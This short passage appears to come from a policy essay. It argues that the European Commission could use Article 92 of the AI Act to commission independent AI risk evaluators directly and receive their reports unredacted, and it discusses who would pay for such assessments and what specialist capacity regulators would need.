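At least where it suspects a serious risk, the Commission could use Article 92 of the AI Act, without a new law, to appoint METR or Apollo as its own experts, set the question and receive the report before anyone redacts it. It would have to pay them itself, because the Act has no equivalent of the German rule that lets a ministry recover an expert's fees from the operator. For routine assessments, parliaments would need to write such a rule, and they would need an authority with enough specialists to notice when a report omits something important.
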